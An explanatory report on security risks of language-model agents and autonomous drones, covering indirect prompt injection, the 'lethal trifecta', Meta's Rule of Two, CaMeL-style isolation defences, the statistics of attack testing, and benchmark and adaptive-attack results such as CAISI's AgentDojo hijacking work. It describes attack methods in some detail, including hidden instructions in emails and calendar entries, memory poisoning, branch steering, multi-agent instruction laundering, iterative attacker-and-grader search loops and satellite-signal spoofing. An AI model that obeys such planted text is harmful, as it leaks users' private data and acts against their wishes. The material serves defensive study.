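# Security risks of AI agents and autonomous drones: why their vulnerabilities are hard to find and fix

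## How agents and autonomous drones turn inputs into actions

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can send an email, edit a file or buy a ticket as well as answer a question. An autonomous drone is an unmanned aircraft whose onboard software decides at least part of its flight or task without a pilot's command. Although they are built from very different parts, both turn outside input (a web page, a camera image, a satellite signal) into actions, often without anyone checking the step in between. Someone who controls part of that input may therefore gain some control over the action. Security work on these systems covers the weaknesses that allow this, how people find them, and how long they go unfixed.

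The term "AI agent" has no settled definition. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, loosely defines an agent as a system that uses external tools to carry out goal-directed tasks for a user. Chu's definition, in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), also requires the system to keep state over several turns and form plans. A chatbot that runs a single web search is an agent under the Forum's definition but probably not under Chu's.

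### One agent task, step by step

Suppose an assistant can search a user's inbox and files and send email. The user types, "Send Dana the contract she asked for."

Before the model runs, the ordinary software around it, called the harness, assembles a text called the prompt. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The prompt contains the developer's instructions, a description of every available tool, notes on the working environment, the conversation so far and the user's request. Each message has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in decreasing order of priority) that indicates how much weight the model should give its content. The software converts the whole prompt into tokens, which are integers that represent pieces of text, and the model generates new tokens in response.

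Those new tokens form either a final answer or a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments. Here the model's first output would be a request to search the inbox for "Dana" and "contract". According to Anthropic's developer documentation, *How tool use works*, the model never runs anything itself. It emits the request, other software performs the operation, and the result is added to the conversation. The harness runs the search, appends the matching emails to the prompt and queries the model again. With Dana's email now in its context, the model emits a call that searches the files, and then one that sends the contract. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer, such as "I have sent Dana the contract", by which time the file has already left the account. Bolin likewise observes that a coding agent's main output is often the code it has changed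 on the user's machine, not the message at the end.

Tool outputs enter the same context as the user's request. Chu notes that they typically carry no explicit mark of how far to trust them. Codex does label tool results, but the label identifies where the text came from, not whether its contents can be trusted. An email that matches the search might come from a stranger and contain hidden instructions to collect sensitive messages and forward them. If the agent follows those instructions, the stranger has carried out an indirect prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in material an agent reads. The attack can work because the model receives instructions and data through the same channel.

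The planted text can also remain after the step that introduced it. A model can process only a limited number of tokens at once (its context window), and an agent may make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, so Codex replaces a conversation with a shorter version once the conversation passes a set length. Many agents also keep a memory across sessions. The Frontier Model Forum warns that corrupt information in such a memory can keep influencing an agent's actions long after the original source has disappeared.

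Tool calls pass through the harness, so it is the natural place to log, check or stop them. However, calls do not all take the same route. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers, and several rounds of these calls can finish before the developer's application receives a response. Codex runs its built-in command-line tool in a sandbox, an environment that limits access to files and the network. The sandbox does not cover tools from MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools or data to agents through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol. Bolin writes that those tools have to enforce their own guardrails. An auditor therefore needs to know, for each tool, which program executes the call and whose limits apply.

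### The drone's chain

A drone that follows a walking person repeats a similar sequence many times a second. In a typical system built on PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, a small computer called the flight controller keeps the aircraft stable, a companion computer handles computer vision, and a radio connects both to a ground station.

A drone starts by reading its sensors. Accelerometers and gyroscopes measure motion, and a satellite-navigation receiver, a compass and a barometer supply position, heading and height. Most motion-sensor drivers in PX4 take 1,000 samples a second and publish a combined reading 250 times a second.

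From these readings the autopilot estimates where the aircraft is and how it is moving. Motion sensors alone will not do: according to ArduPilot's *Extended Kalman Filter Navigation Overview and Tuning*, documentation for the other leading open-source autopilot, their errors add up so fast that the estimate holds for only a few seconds. Both autopilots use an extended Kalman filter, an algorithm that predicts the aircraft's state from the motion sensors and corrects the prediction whenever another sensor delivers a measurement. For a single quantity, such as distance north of the take-off point, the textbook form of the correction is

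new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction), with K = P / (P + R)

where P is the variance of the prediction's error and R the variance of the measurement's error. If the two are equal, K is one half, and a receiver that reports a position 10 metres too far north shifts the estimate by 5 metres. The filter has no access to the true position. A counterfeit satellite signal shifts the estimate in just the same way, unless a plausibility check rejects it, and the aircraft then flies to correct an error that does not exist. Security researchers call this kind of deception sensor spoofing: someone feeds a machine false physical signals.

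*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) describes how drones that follow people usually handle the next step, object recognition. A neural network stores an image of the target as a template, then searches each new frame for it and outputs boxes around possible matches, each with a confidence score. The software keeps the box with the highest score.

Planning in this kind of drone is mostly geometry. The drone turns, rolls or climbs to keep the box in the middle of the picture, and moves forward or back to keep the box at its original size. A shrinking box normally means the person is walking away, so the drone flies closer. Other drones instead follow a mission, which is a list of geographic waypoints that an operator uploaded.

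Either way, the planner outputs a setpoint, the aircraft's target position. A controller compares it with the estimated position and computes the tilt and thrust needed to close the gap. A component called the mixer then converts these into commands for individual motors. The motors move the aircraft, the sensors measure the movement, and the cycle repeats.

Operators can send commands over the radio link using MAVLink, a widely used message protocol between drones and ground stations. They can upload a mission, change flight parameters, set the home position or draw a geofence, a boundary the aircraft should not cross. Losing the link can also act as an input. *Mission (Im)Possible* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how the autopilot can automatically switch flight mode and return to the launch point when the battery is low or the link is lost.

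A harness can hold an outgoing email until a person approves it, but a person can't approve motor commands that change hundreds of times a second. Undoing a bad action is also harder in the air. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots and other machines that act physically, argues that the same command can be safe in one physical state and dangerous in another, and that small errors grow as they pass from perception to planning to control. It adds that these modules rarely pass along estimates of their uncertainty. For instance, if a tracker forwards only its highest-scoring bounding box, the planner can't tell whether another box scored almost as high.

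### Where a language model may sit

The chain above does not need a language model. Designers have traditionally built drone autonomy on onboard processing of images and sensor data, as Ramos Silva and Burke (2026) point out in *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness*. Their example is a 2023 racing drone that learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning) and beat expert human pilots. Spoofed signals or misleading images might affect such a drone, but a planted sentence would not.

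When designers add a language model to a drone, it normally makes the high-level decisions. Ma and colleagues place it in the decision layer, as an alternative to a rule-based planner or a learned policy. Ramos Silva and Burke built an MCP server with 98 tools, including commands to take off, fly to a location and land. The model calls a tool, and the server checks the call and, if it accepts it, sends the command to the autopilot over MAVLink. The model works on a scale of seconds, while the control loops that keep the aircraft level run on board hundreds of times a second and continue if the network fails.

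Designs differ greatly in how much the model can do in flight. Of 22 earlier systems that Ramos Silva and Burke surveyed, 12 have no agent loop. In these, the model writes a program, a mission file or an interpreted command once and takes no further part. Only three systems put structured tool calls in a loop, all in simulation, and only one of the 22 ran its model on the flying aircraft. If the model writes just one mission file, an attacker has to reach it before take-off, but a model that stays in the loop may take in new material during the flight, including planted instructions.

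### Vulnerabilities, malfunctions and unsanctioned actions

When an agent sends a file to the wrong person or a drone flies into a tree, the failure can have quite different causes, and the cause largely determines who finds the problem and how to fix it.

A vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone make a system break a security or safety rule its operator relies on. The email assistant has one because a stranger can hide instructions in an email that make it forward private messages. Ordinary use will rarely reveal this weakness, because honest senders do not write such emails. Someone has to try the attack, whether a security researcher, the developer's own testers or a criminal. To block the attack, the Frontier Model Forum suggests that the assistant process mail only from trusted senders, see only part of the inbox, or send only to approved recipients. Each restriction also makes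 the assistant less useful.

In a malfunction, software departs from what its designers intended without an attacker's involvement. Liang and colleagues describe one in PX4. Suppose the home position is 100 metres above sea level and the next waypoint is 50 metres above home. The autopilot computes a target of 150 metres and flies towards it. During the flight, the operator changes the home altitude to 120 metres. The arrival check now uses a target of 170 metres, while the flight controls still use 150. If the arrival tolerance is below 20 metres, the autopilot never marks the waypoint as reached, and the drone circles it indefinitely. An operator may notice the odd flight, or a developer may reproduce it in a simulator. The fix is an ordinary code change, such as recomputing the target whenever the home altitude changes.

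Liang and colleagues call this defect a vulnerability, and the difference between the two is small here. If an outsider could send the command that changes the home altitude, they could use the defect to strand the aircraft.

An unsanctioned action is a harmful or out-of-scope act that an agent takes without an attacker causing it. For example, Ramos Silva and Burke write that a language model without a tool for waiting will issue the commands to take off and to fly to a destination in immediate succession, and the drone flies into the ground before it has gained height. Both commands are valid and the autopilot executes them correctly, but the model sends the second too soon. People find such failures by watching an agent work or reading its logs afterwards, and the next run may go differently. There is also no faulty line of code to correct. Ramos Silva and Burke added a tool for waiting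 and monitoring, which gave the model another option without changing the model itself.

The Frontier Model Forum uses one term, "misaligned agent actions", for prompt injection, mistaken instructions and compounding errors. This grouping is reasonable for a company that wants to contain damage, since tight permissions help against all three, but it is less useful to the person who has to fix the problem. A log entry showing a file sent to the wrong address looks the same in each case, so an investigator needs a record of everything the model read before it acted to tell the causes apart.

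### The life of a vulnerability

Someone introduces a weakness, someone discovers and reports it, the owner confirms it and writes a fix, and users install the fix. How long users stay exposed depends on the time from deployment to discovery and the time from discovery to an installed fix.

An agent can become vulnerable through a change in what it connects to, whereas a vulnerability in conventional software usually starts with a particular change to the code. The email attack requires an agent that reads untrusted text, can reach private data and can send messages out, a combination that some practitioners call the "lethal trifecta". Each tool may work exactly as its maker intended, and the weakness appears only when somebody, possibly the user, connects the last one.

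Red teaming and fuzzing are among the handful of methods used to find flaws. Red teaming is an authorised attempt to break a system to find its weaknesses. Fuzzing runs software on very many generated inputs to provoke failures. It works best when failures are easy to detect, as crashes are, but the circling drone's software did not crash. The first delay is also hard to measure, because it ends only when somebody finds the flaw. An average over known flaws leaves out those not yet found, so it probably understates the delay.

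Someone who finds a flaw and wants it fixed will often choose coordinated disclosure, which means reporting it privately to the owner and publishing it after a fix or a deadline, often 90 days. The owner then tries to reproduce the problem. If the drone runs PX4, this can be done on an ordinary computer, because PX4 includes a simulation layer that runs the flight code. An attack on a language model may work on one attempt and fail on the next, so testers repeat it and report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve their goal. The rate means little without the number of attempts, the attacker's skill and the target. If an attack succeeds 2 per cent of the time, an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts has about an 87 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰).

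Once the owner has confirmed a flaw, the flaw may receive a CVE record, an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. A flaw that a company quietly fixes on its own servers may never get a record, so outsiders have little evidence for dating it.

The operator of a hosted assistant can fix a vulnerability for all users by changing the software once, but drone owners generally have to load new firmware onto each aircraft. The corrected code for an open-source autopilot is public as soon as the developers merge it, so an attacker can study the flaw while drones that haven't been updated still have it.

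## Arguments from design: mixed instructions and the limits of testing

The email assistant receives its owner's request and Dana's message as one sequence of tokens. An engineer could predict from that fact alone, before anyone had attacked such a product, that a stranger's email might steer the assistant. Engineers can use arguments of this kind to judge which weaknesses are likely to outlast a patch and how many tests it would take to rule a weakness out, but not to determine how often attacks succeed.

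### One stream of tokens

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave the first full statement of the problem for applications built on language models. People already knew that users could get a chatbot to break its rules. Greshake and colleagues asked what happens when someone other than the user writes the text the model reads. They argued that once an application retrieves web pages or emails, processing that text is much like running a program written by a stranger.

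They showed this on Bing Chat, a search assistant that ran on GPT-4. Instructions on a web page, invisible to the user, affected the assistant when it read the page. They also described emails that would make an assistant forward the same hidden text to other people, as a computer worm does, and injections that copy themselves into an assistant's memory. The attacker needs little technical skill and no access to the model, only a way to put text where the application will read it. They demonstrated what could happen but did not report success rates.

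Older software had a similar flaw, called SQL injection. SQL is a language for querying databases, and a carelessly written website may build an SQL command by pasting a visitor's text into it. If the text contains characters that end the expected value and begin a new command, the database runs the visitor's command. Parameterised queries, also called prepared statements, prevent this by sending the command with an empty slot and supplying the visitor's text separately. The command is already fixed when the text fills the slot, so the database treats the text only as a value.

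*StruQ* (2024) proposes the same change for language models, with an interface that takes the prompt and the data as two separate inputs. A database enforces the separation in its parser, but a model has to learn it in training. The roles that Codex attaches to messages have the same limitation, because nothing forces the model to respect them.

In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a warning by David C against comparing prompt injection with SQL injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* argues that a model doesn't distinguish instructions from data and only predicts the next token. Suppose a recruiter asks a model to score CVs, and one candidate has hidden a request for approval in the text. Developers can train the model to ignore such requests, mark the CV as data or try to detect the attack. According to David C, these methods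 all try to impose a distinction that the model itself doesn't make, so prompt injection may never be fully mitigated as SQL injection can be. Developers who know SQL injection may expect an equivalent fix and build products that depend on it.

The argument is strong against any promise of a guarantee from the model itself, but weaker as a forecast of how well models will perform. A model that predicts the next token can still learn to treat an email differently from its user's request, and training may make failures rare. The disagreement is then about how rare failures need to be when an attacker can keep trying.

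### The confused deputy

Security engineers call a program that misuses its authority on someone else's behalf a "confused deputy". The term comes from Norm Hardy's 1988 article about a compiler, a program that translates source code. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. A user told it to write its debugging output to a file in that directory that held the billing records. The user didn't have permission to change this file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the records.

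The email assistant can be confused in the same way. A stranger can't open the user's inbox, but the assistant can, and the stranger can send it mail. If the assistant obeys a planted instruction to forward private messages, the mail server receives a valid request from an authorised account, so checking who made the request won't reveal anything wrong.

Hardy's compiler can be fixed by requiring the user to hand over a permission together with the file name, so that the compiler writes the user's output with the user's authority. David C argues in a post that a language model is instead "inherently confusable", because any text in the prompt may affect what it asks for, and that designers should therefore limit what a confused model can do. David C recommends that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's, a rule that came out of an online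 discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista.

This rule would make the email assistant much less useful. Dana has no right to search the user's files, so once the assistant has read her email, it would have no right to search them either. The rule stops the attack, but it also stops the assistant from fetching the contract she asked for.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

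Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", also named the "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and external communication, which the email assistant combines. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, advises users to avoid the combination entirely, because an attacker needs all three parts to steal data. The untrusted content carries the attacker's instructions to the assistant, which then sends the private data out through the external channel.

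Taking away an agent's access to private data, its exposure to untrusted content or its ability to send information out is harder than it sounds. An inbox supplies both private data and untrusted content, and even a tool that only loads images from the web can send information out. Willison notes that vendors fixed almost all of the publicly reported cases promptly, usually by blocking the way information got out. But a vendor can't do this for a user who connects one company's file tool to another company's email tool. He has little faith in products that claim to detect 95 per cent of attacks, because he considers that rate a failing grade in web security.

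Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar list into a design rule. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an unsupervised agent should have no more than two of these three properties in one session: processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change state or communicate externally. An agent with all three should be supervised by a person or another reliable check. "Changing state" covers actions such as deleting a record, which Willison's trifecta leaves out.

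Meta works through an email assistant of its own. The table applies its three options to Dana's contract.

| Property given up | Restriction in Meta's example | What happens to Dana's contract |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrustworthy inputs | The assistant reads mail only from trusted senders | It arrives if the user has listed Dana, and if Dana herself wrote the email |
| Sensitive systems or private data | The assistant runs in a test environment with no real data | The assistant can't find it |
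| Changing state or communicating | The assistant writes only to trusted recipients, or a person checks the draft | It arrives if Dana is an approved recipient or the user approves the message |

An agent may also switch configurations during a session. For example, it could browse the web first and then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Meta concedes that a user may confirm a warning without reading it, and that the rule doesn't address an agent's own mistakes.

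Willison raised another objection in *New prompt injection papers* (2025). Meta's diagram marks the combination of untrustworthy inputs and changing state as safe, but an agent with no private data can still do damage if a stranger's text controls what it changes. Meta could reply that anything worth damaging counts as a "sensitive system". The rule would then hold, but whether it classed an agent as safe would depend on which systems the designer had thought to call sensitive.

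### Signals that a drone has to trust

A drone can hardly follow the Rule of Two. It acts on the physical world and is itself a system worth protecting. It also can't do without untrusted input, because it soon loses track of its position without satellite signals, a camera or some other outside reference. Anyone close enough may be able to transmit a radio signal or put a misleading picture in front of the camera.

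A perfect boundary between instructions and data would not solve this, because a counterfeit position is data, and the autopilot would correctly treat it as data even though it is false. To catch it, the designer needs evidence about the reading itself, such as a signature on the signal or a second sensor that the attacker can't easily deceive in the same way. Ma and colleagues call the environment the attack surface and point out that a physical manipulation may keep working across different models and after software updates, since new firmware doesn't remove a pattern painted on a wall.

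The drone's own movement then changes what it senses. If a drone following a walker wrongly registers the walker as getting smaller, it flies forward and takes its next picture from the new position, so the mistake changes the evidence the drone will use to correct it. Ma and colleagues write that safety is not compositional over time, meaning that each decision may look reasonable by itself while the flight as a whole becomes dangerous.

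This also limits what a tester can learn from recordings. A tester can use old footage to check whether the software recognises a person, but needs a simulator or a real flight to find out where the drone would have ended up, because recorded footage doesn't change when the drone turns. An email agent has a milder version of the same problem, since its search terms determine which emails it reads next.

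### Rebuilding the boundary outside the model

Even if no model can guarantee the separation of instructions from data, the software around it might. In 2023 Willison proposed the Dual LLM pattern, which divides the work between two models. A privileged model plans the task and calls tools but is never given untrusted text. That text goes to a quarantined model, which has no access to tools. The software stores the quarantined model's output in a variable, and the privileged model can refer to the variable by name but cannot read its contents.

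The pattern has a flaw, which Debenedetti and colleagues identified in 2025 when they introduced CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind. Willison (2025) explains their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. Text planted in the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead. The planner can't see the address, so it sends the document to the attacker, even though every step it takes is one the user wanted.

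CaMeL also has the planner write the whole task as a program in a restricted form of Python, using only the user's request. A special interpreter runs the program and keeps tags on every value. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes these tags as recording where a value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a security policy written as a short piece of code.

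For Dana's contract, the program might search the inbox, ask the quarantined model which document she wants, fetch that document, and send it to her address in the user's contacts. A planted instruction to forward the inbox has no effect, because the program contains no such step and the quarantined model can't call tools. Planted text could still make the quarantined model return the wrong document name, so that the program fetches the payroll file. The interpreter would then block the email or ask the user, because a policy checks the recipient against the file's tag, which does not list Dana as a reader. Without that policy, Dana would receive the payroll file.

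Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, set out the rules for combining tags. A value that depends on any untrusted input is untrusted. Its permitted readers are those who may read every input, so if Ann, Ben and Cleo may read one document and Ben, Cleo and Dev another, only Ben and Cleo may read a summary of both:

{Ann, Ben, Cleo} ∩ {Ben, Cleo, Dev} = {Ben, Cleo}

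An email passes the data-flow policy only if all its recipients belong to the resulting set of permitted readers. The policy is deliberately cautious. As a task draws on more sources, this set can only stay the same or shrink, so the interpreter will refuse some harmless messages.

CaMeL's designers tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks with planted attacks, and wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" the benchmark. That describes its security better than its usefulness, since Kolluri and colleagues report that CaMeL and similar defences reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30 per cent. These defences can also be slow. On a subset of tasks, Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, measured a runtime overhead of 12.95 times for CaMeL and 1.63 times for their own system.

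Kolluri and colleagues think the usual comparison exaggerates how much defenses reduce an agent's usefulness. Commercial agents often ask a person before they do anything consequential. In a benchmark, the undefended agent acts as if that person had approved everything, while the defended agent gets no approvals. They instead measure the share of tasks an agent completes with at most k approvals. By this measure, even a basic tagging system can help, because it requests approval only for actions it can't clear by itself. On AgentDojo, it needed up to 1.5 times fewer approvals without completing fewer tasks.

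Their own agent, Prudentia, tells the planner about the policies so that it can plan around them. It needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than an earlier design called FIDES. One method is to ask the user to vouch for a source instead of for each action. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user approves the email once and the agent carries out the list. This saves nine interruptions, but a user who overlooks a hidden line in the email has authorised that too. The experiments assumed users would approve the blocked actions in completed tasks, so they don't show how carefully real people would check.

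### What the separation leaves out

The to-do list also shows a limit of CaMeL, whose program can't take its steps from material the agent reads along the way. Some ordinary requests require the agent to follow instructions in that material. Li and colleagues give the example of a website that emails a login code with directions for entering it. Luca Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept the restriction in a 2025 paper on design patterns for agents. In the abstract, which Willison reproduces, they write that their patterns deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks.

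Agents that operate a computer through its screen are a harder case. A command to send an email has a clear meaning, but a click at certain coordinates may log in, delete a file or open a malicious site, so a policy for clicks is difficult to write. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write out every contingency in advance. Its programs averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL on AgentDojo. The agent kept up to 57 per cent of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks.

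They also found an attack that gets around the separation, and they call it branch steering. A sensible plan includes a step for closing cookie notices. If an advertisement looks like a cookie notice, the agent may click on it and land on the attacker's site. The agent follows its original plan exactly, but it acts on false output from the image-reading model, just as a drone acts on false readings from a spoofed sensor.

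Another gap appears when one agent delegates work to others. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents and protected each with CaMeL. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applications. The coordinating agent had the applications summarised and put the summary into its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as its user's words, including an instruction that someone had planted in the database. It emailed the applicants' details to an outsider, even though each agent had worked as designed.

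The repair is to pass instructions and untrusted values between agents through separate channels. In a benchmark with several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0 per cent with the separate channels, though the agents completed fewer tasks. An average of 0.2 per cent could easily be mistaken for safety, but Peters-Gill and colleagues had already built an attack that exploited the gap.

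Other work from 2026 aims to define precisely what such designs guarantee. *ToolFence* checks the arguments of each call, because an attacker may change only the recipient of a payment and not the tool used to make it. However, a language model decides whether to grant a permission that a task needs but nobody foresaw, so the design again depends partly on a model's judgement. *CaMeLoT* adds verification of the plan before it runs. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) argues that neither CaMeL nor FIDES offers a sound guarantee for agents that write and run arbitrary code.

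*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) compares an agent with an imaginary twin that runs the same plan but never follows instructions in untrusted text. The agent is "relatively secure" if every leak it has is also present in the twin. Dongol gives a machine-checked proof that an agent meets this standard if it permanently loses every tool an injection could misuse as soon as it reads anything untrusted. The proof assumes that each injection triggers a single call and that the model follows injections on a schedule fixed in advance. In Dana's case, the assistant would lose the ability to send email when it opened her message. This is close to the NCSC's rule about privileges and has the same drawback.

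On balance, the reply to the NCSC succeeds when the user's request determines the agent's steps and somebody has written good policies. Ordinary software can then stop a stranger from adding an action, though it can't tell whether the data is true. The same checks are useful when there is no attacker, which is why OpenAI, in its guidance on agents in companies, asks for authorisation controls that still work when an agent is "mistaken or misaligned".

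### What a clean test can establish

Developers who don't want such a narrow agent have to rely on the model's behaviour, and so on testing. Suppose they make n attack attempts and none succeeds. If every attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5 per cent chance:

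(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 100 clean attempts the true rate could still be about 3 per cent, and after 600 it could be 0.5 per cent.

If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, an attacker's chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. When p is 0.5 per cent, that chance is about 39 per cent after 100 attempts and 99 per cent after 1,000. So a developer could run 600 tests, see no failures, and release an assistant that a spammer with 1,000 emails would almost certainly break. To show that the spammer's chance is below 1 per cent, the developer would need an upper bound on p of about 0.001 per cent, which takes some 300,000 tests without a failure.

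Long tasks have a similar problem even without an attacker. If an agent takes 50 independent steps and gets each one right 99 per cent of the time, it gets all of them right with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 per cent. For the whole task to succeed 99 per cent of the time, each step would have to be about 99.98 per cent reliable. Showing that a single kind of step is that reliable would take around 15,000 trials without a failure.

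These figures are also valid only if the test detects every failure. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) recorded no leaks in 15,000 attacks on defences that included an output filter, which gives an upper bound of 0.02 per cent on the leak rate. But the filter and the program that counted leaks both searched for exact pieces of the protected text, so both would have missed a secret that leaked in another form. The study comes largely from Swept AI, a company that sells tools for this kind of verification.

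### Where the arithmetic breaks down

Real attempts are seldom independent. An average success rate of 0.5 per cent might mean that any email works once in 200 tries, or that one wording in 200 works every time and the others never do. In the second case, an attacker who picks one email at random and sends it 100 times has a 0.5 per cent chance of success, not 39 per cent. Sending 100 different wordings raises the chance to roughly 39 per cent, and once one works, the attacker can use it on every other customer.

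The steps of a task depend on each other too. If each of 50 steps succeeds 99 per cent of the time, the chance that all succeed can be anywhere from 50 per cent, if no two steps ever fail in the same attempt, to 99 per cent, if they always fail together. An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes may have a higher chance of finishing than either figure. On a drone, a small error early in the flight can make every later step less reliable, so 99 per cent would be the wrong figure for those steps.

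A more serious weakness of the 3/n bound is that it applies only to inputs like the ones in the test, and an attacker can pick others. If one email in a million reliably takes over the assistant, a developer who tests 1,000 random emails will miss it 99.9 per cent of the time and report a bound of 0.3 per cent. That bound is correct for random emails, but an attacker who has found the right one will succeed every time. More random tests hardly help, so testers have to search for bad inputs as an attacker would. Even a search that finds nothing doesn't yield a bound, because a better searcher might have succeeded. Only a proof can cover untried inputs, and only while its assumptions hold.

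A tester also has to choose which configuration of the agent to test. With ten tools that a user can switch on or off, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, configurations. If each tool has three settings (off, ask first, always allow), there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049. Running 1,000 tests on each of these would take 59 million runs, and even if no test failed, the upper bound on each configuration's failure rate would still be 0.3 per cent. Many configurations will behave alike, so testers can group them, but testing each tool separately would miss the lethal trifecta, because it is a property of combinations.

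Testing also has to cover memory, because planted text that the assistant has stored may take effect weeks later, in an unrelated session. None of the benchmarks in Chu's survey of 116 papers tests for this, although Chu alone classified the papers and the selection leaves out most industry reports. For a drone, conditions such as wind, light, battery charge and position vary continuously. Ma and colleagues conclude that checking a command once before execution can't establish that it is safe.

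When the supplier updates the model, the old test results no longer describe the system customers use. Some attacks that used to fail may now work, even if others stop working. Developers can rerun their saved attacks, but they found those attacks by searching for weaknesses in the old model, so the rerun may miss new ones.

Design choices can reduce the amount of testing needed. Removing one of the ten tools cuts the number of configurations by two thirds, to 19,683. A permission check in ordinary code returns the same result however persuasive the email was, so developers can test it with conventional methods and don't have to repeat every test when the model changes. They do have to review it again when a user connects another tool.

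## Experiments on language-model agents: fixed tests, adaptive attacks and competitions

People and programs can both search for new attacks, but in many tests of agents the tester only replays a fixed list of attacks that worked on some earlier model and counts how many still work. Such tests are easy to run and repeat, but some have produced attack success rates near zero for agents that a persistent attacker could hijack almost every time.

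### AgentDojo, a fixed test

AgentDojo is a popular test of this kind. Researchers at ETH Zurich released it in 2024, and CaMeL's designers later used it. Every scenario in its four simulated settings pairs a user's task with an injection task, which is what the attacker wants the agent to do. For instance, the user asks who is coming to an event, and the attacker has planted instructions in the calendar entry for the agent to email a stranger. The attack succeeds if the agent sends that email, whether or not the user also gets the guest list.

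Software inspects the simulated accounts afterwards, so nobody has to judge the agent's intent. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, a guide to running the test, explains that the test measures both usefulness and resistance to attack. Both measures are necessary because an agent that did nothing would resist every attack but be useless.

AgentDojo's weak point is the wording of its standard attack, which always uses the same template to present the injection task as an important instruction. A model that has learned to ignore this template will score well even if it follows the same request when it is worded differently. The test also runs each attack only once and reports an average in which an attack that sends a harmless email counts as much as one that steals a file.

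The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined these problems in work first published in January 2025. Its agent ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the models most resistant to AgentDojo's attacks. According to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time. Staff from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) then used some of the office tasks to write new attacks for this model, and tried them on office tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81 per cent of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about what the user is doing.

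CAISI also added more damaging injection tasks, such as running a program from an untrusted address or sending all the user's cloud files to a stranger, and the agent often carried them out. The average success rate across five injection tasks was 57 per cent, but individual rates varied widely. Attempts to make the agent run a malicious program often succeeded. An elaborate attack that involved stealing files and then demanding a ransom succeeded less often, but it would do far more harm than an unwanted email.

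When CAISI tried each of these attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57 to 80 per cent. It would have risen to nearly 100 per cent if every independent try had a 57 per cent chance of success in every scenario. Repetition evidently helped a lot in some scenarios and hardly at all in others, so an attacker who is stuck may do better to change the wording than to resend the same text.

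### Twelve defences against an adaptive attacker

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker revises in response to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tried such attacks on 12 published defences. Their team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The original papers on most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Ten of the defences were meant to stop prompt injection, and two were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden content out of a model.

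Their attacks all follow the same loop. The attacker writes candidate texts, scores how close each came to working, and uses the most promising ones to write the next batch. In the search version, one language model writes the texts and a second grades each from 1 to 10, so that the attacker can tell which failed attempts are worth building on. The team ran this attack on 80 AgentDojo scenarios, with up to 800 queries for each.

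Two of the defences only change the prompt. Spotlighting adds markers that help the model tell trusted from untrusted text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time against these defences, while the adaptive search succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. Both figures depend on the underlying model. The 1 per cent figure is for Spotlighting on a model that Meta had trained to resist injection. The fixed attack succeeded 28 per cent of the time on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the adaptive search succeeded well under 95 per cent of the time on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini.

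The table gives the team's results for the defences they could add to either model. The last column shows how many ordinary user tasks the agent completed.

| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, GPT-5 Mini | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Marks the boundaries of text | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
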